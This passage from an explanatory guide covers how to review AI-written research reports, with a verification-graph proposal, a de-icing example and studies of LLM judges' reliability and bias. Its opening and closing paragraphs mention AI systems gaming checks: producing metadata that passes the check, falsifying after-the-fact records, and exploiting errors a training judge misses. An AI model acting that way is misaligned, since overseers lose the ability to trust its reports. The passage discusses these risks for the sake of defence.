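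Qian and Ge propose the verification graph but have not tested a working version, and the numbers in the example are illustrative. A graph can also be wrong. If the program that builds it misses the link between the gain and the baseline, the reviewer may never compare the test data.

An AI system could also learn to produce records that pass the check. If it wrote "test" for both scores, the comparison would find no problem. Qian and Ge acknowledge that gamed metadata "moves the proxy problem up one level". One way they suggest building a graph is to have the software record evidence while the agent works. A log that the testing program writes automatically should be harder to falsify than a description the agent writes afterward, provided the agent can't edit the log.

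### Testing the mechanism and the coverage

Suppose the county's report explains that calcium chloride works on colder nights because it gives off heat as it dissolves. It does give off heat, so a source could support that part of the explanation. For step 5, the reviewer can apply Eulig's idea of testing a mechanism under new conditions. If heat were the main reason, a calcium chloride solution already cooled to −25 °C should not melt ice at that temperature. A concentrated solution does melt it, because calcium chloride lowers the freezing point of water much further than rock salt can.

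Published results for cold calcium chloride solutions could replace the experiment. If there are none and an experiment isn't practical, the reviewer should treat the mechanism as untested. The county could still buy calcium chloride based on road trials at −25 °C, but it would need the right mechanism to predict whether spraying a solution would work as well as spreading the solid.

For step 6, the reviewer should write down the county's questions before reading the report, so that the report's emphasis doesn't influence the questions. The county might need to know how much calcium chloride to spread, what it does to steel bridges, and how to store it, since it absorbs moisture from the air.

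### LLM judges as a substitute

There is only poor evidence that a reviewer could replace all six steps by asking an LLM judge whether the report is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

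With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Every other model Baig and colleagues tested, including Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored within the range that guessing could produce.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

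The human figure of 77% applies to pairs of proposals selected because one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both the people and the models might have done better with more time and information.

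*TASTE* also measures agreement with experts' preferences, not whether the experts were right. AI did better on a benchmark based on results, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), in which models chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert used 2.3 times as much computing power (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same results. But the two benchmarks test different skills, and models in *TasteVal* could learn from each experiment before choosing the next. A judge scoring a finished report gets no such feedback.

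General judgments may also depend on writing style. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) analysed 99,277 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to a national research quality assessment. The study averaged the scores that three ChatGPT models gave each article from its title and abstract, then compared these averages with readability scores from a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word.

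ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to harder-to-read abstracts in 23 of 34 fields. Expert scores tended to be higher for such abstracts in only 9 fields, and lower in 6. In engineering, reading difficulty had a correlation of 0.215 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.073 with the experts' scores.

Part of that gap could come from the data. The experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Kousha and Thelwall used department averages, which weaken any correlation. They found a similar gap in six health and life science fields where they had individual scores for 500 articles each, but those scores were Thelwall's own estimates. The study is also correlational, so difficult language may accompany something else that ChatGPT scores highly, such as advanced methods. The models are also no longer current. Even so, a model that gives difficult writing higher scores would be a poor judge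 of generated documents, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing was associated with a lower chance of publication among papers that showed signs of AI use.

LLM judges are more useful for specific questions within the sequence, such as whether a passage supports a claim. They can get these wrong too, but a person can estimate how often by checking a sample of their verdicts against the sources. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* gives a statistical framework for assessing this kind of reliability. The reviewer should avoid any judge used to train the writing model, because the model may have learned which errors that judge misses.
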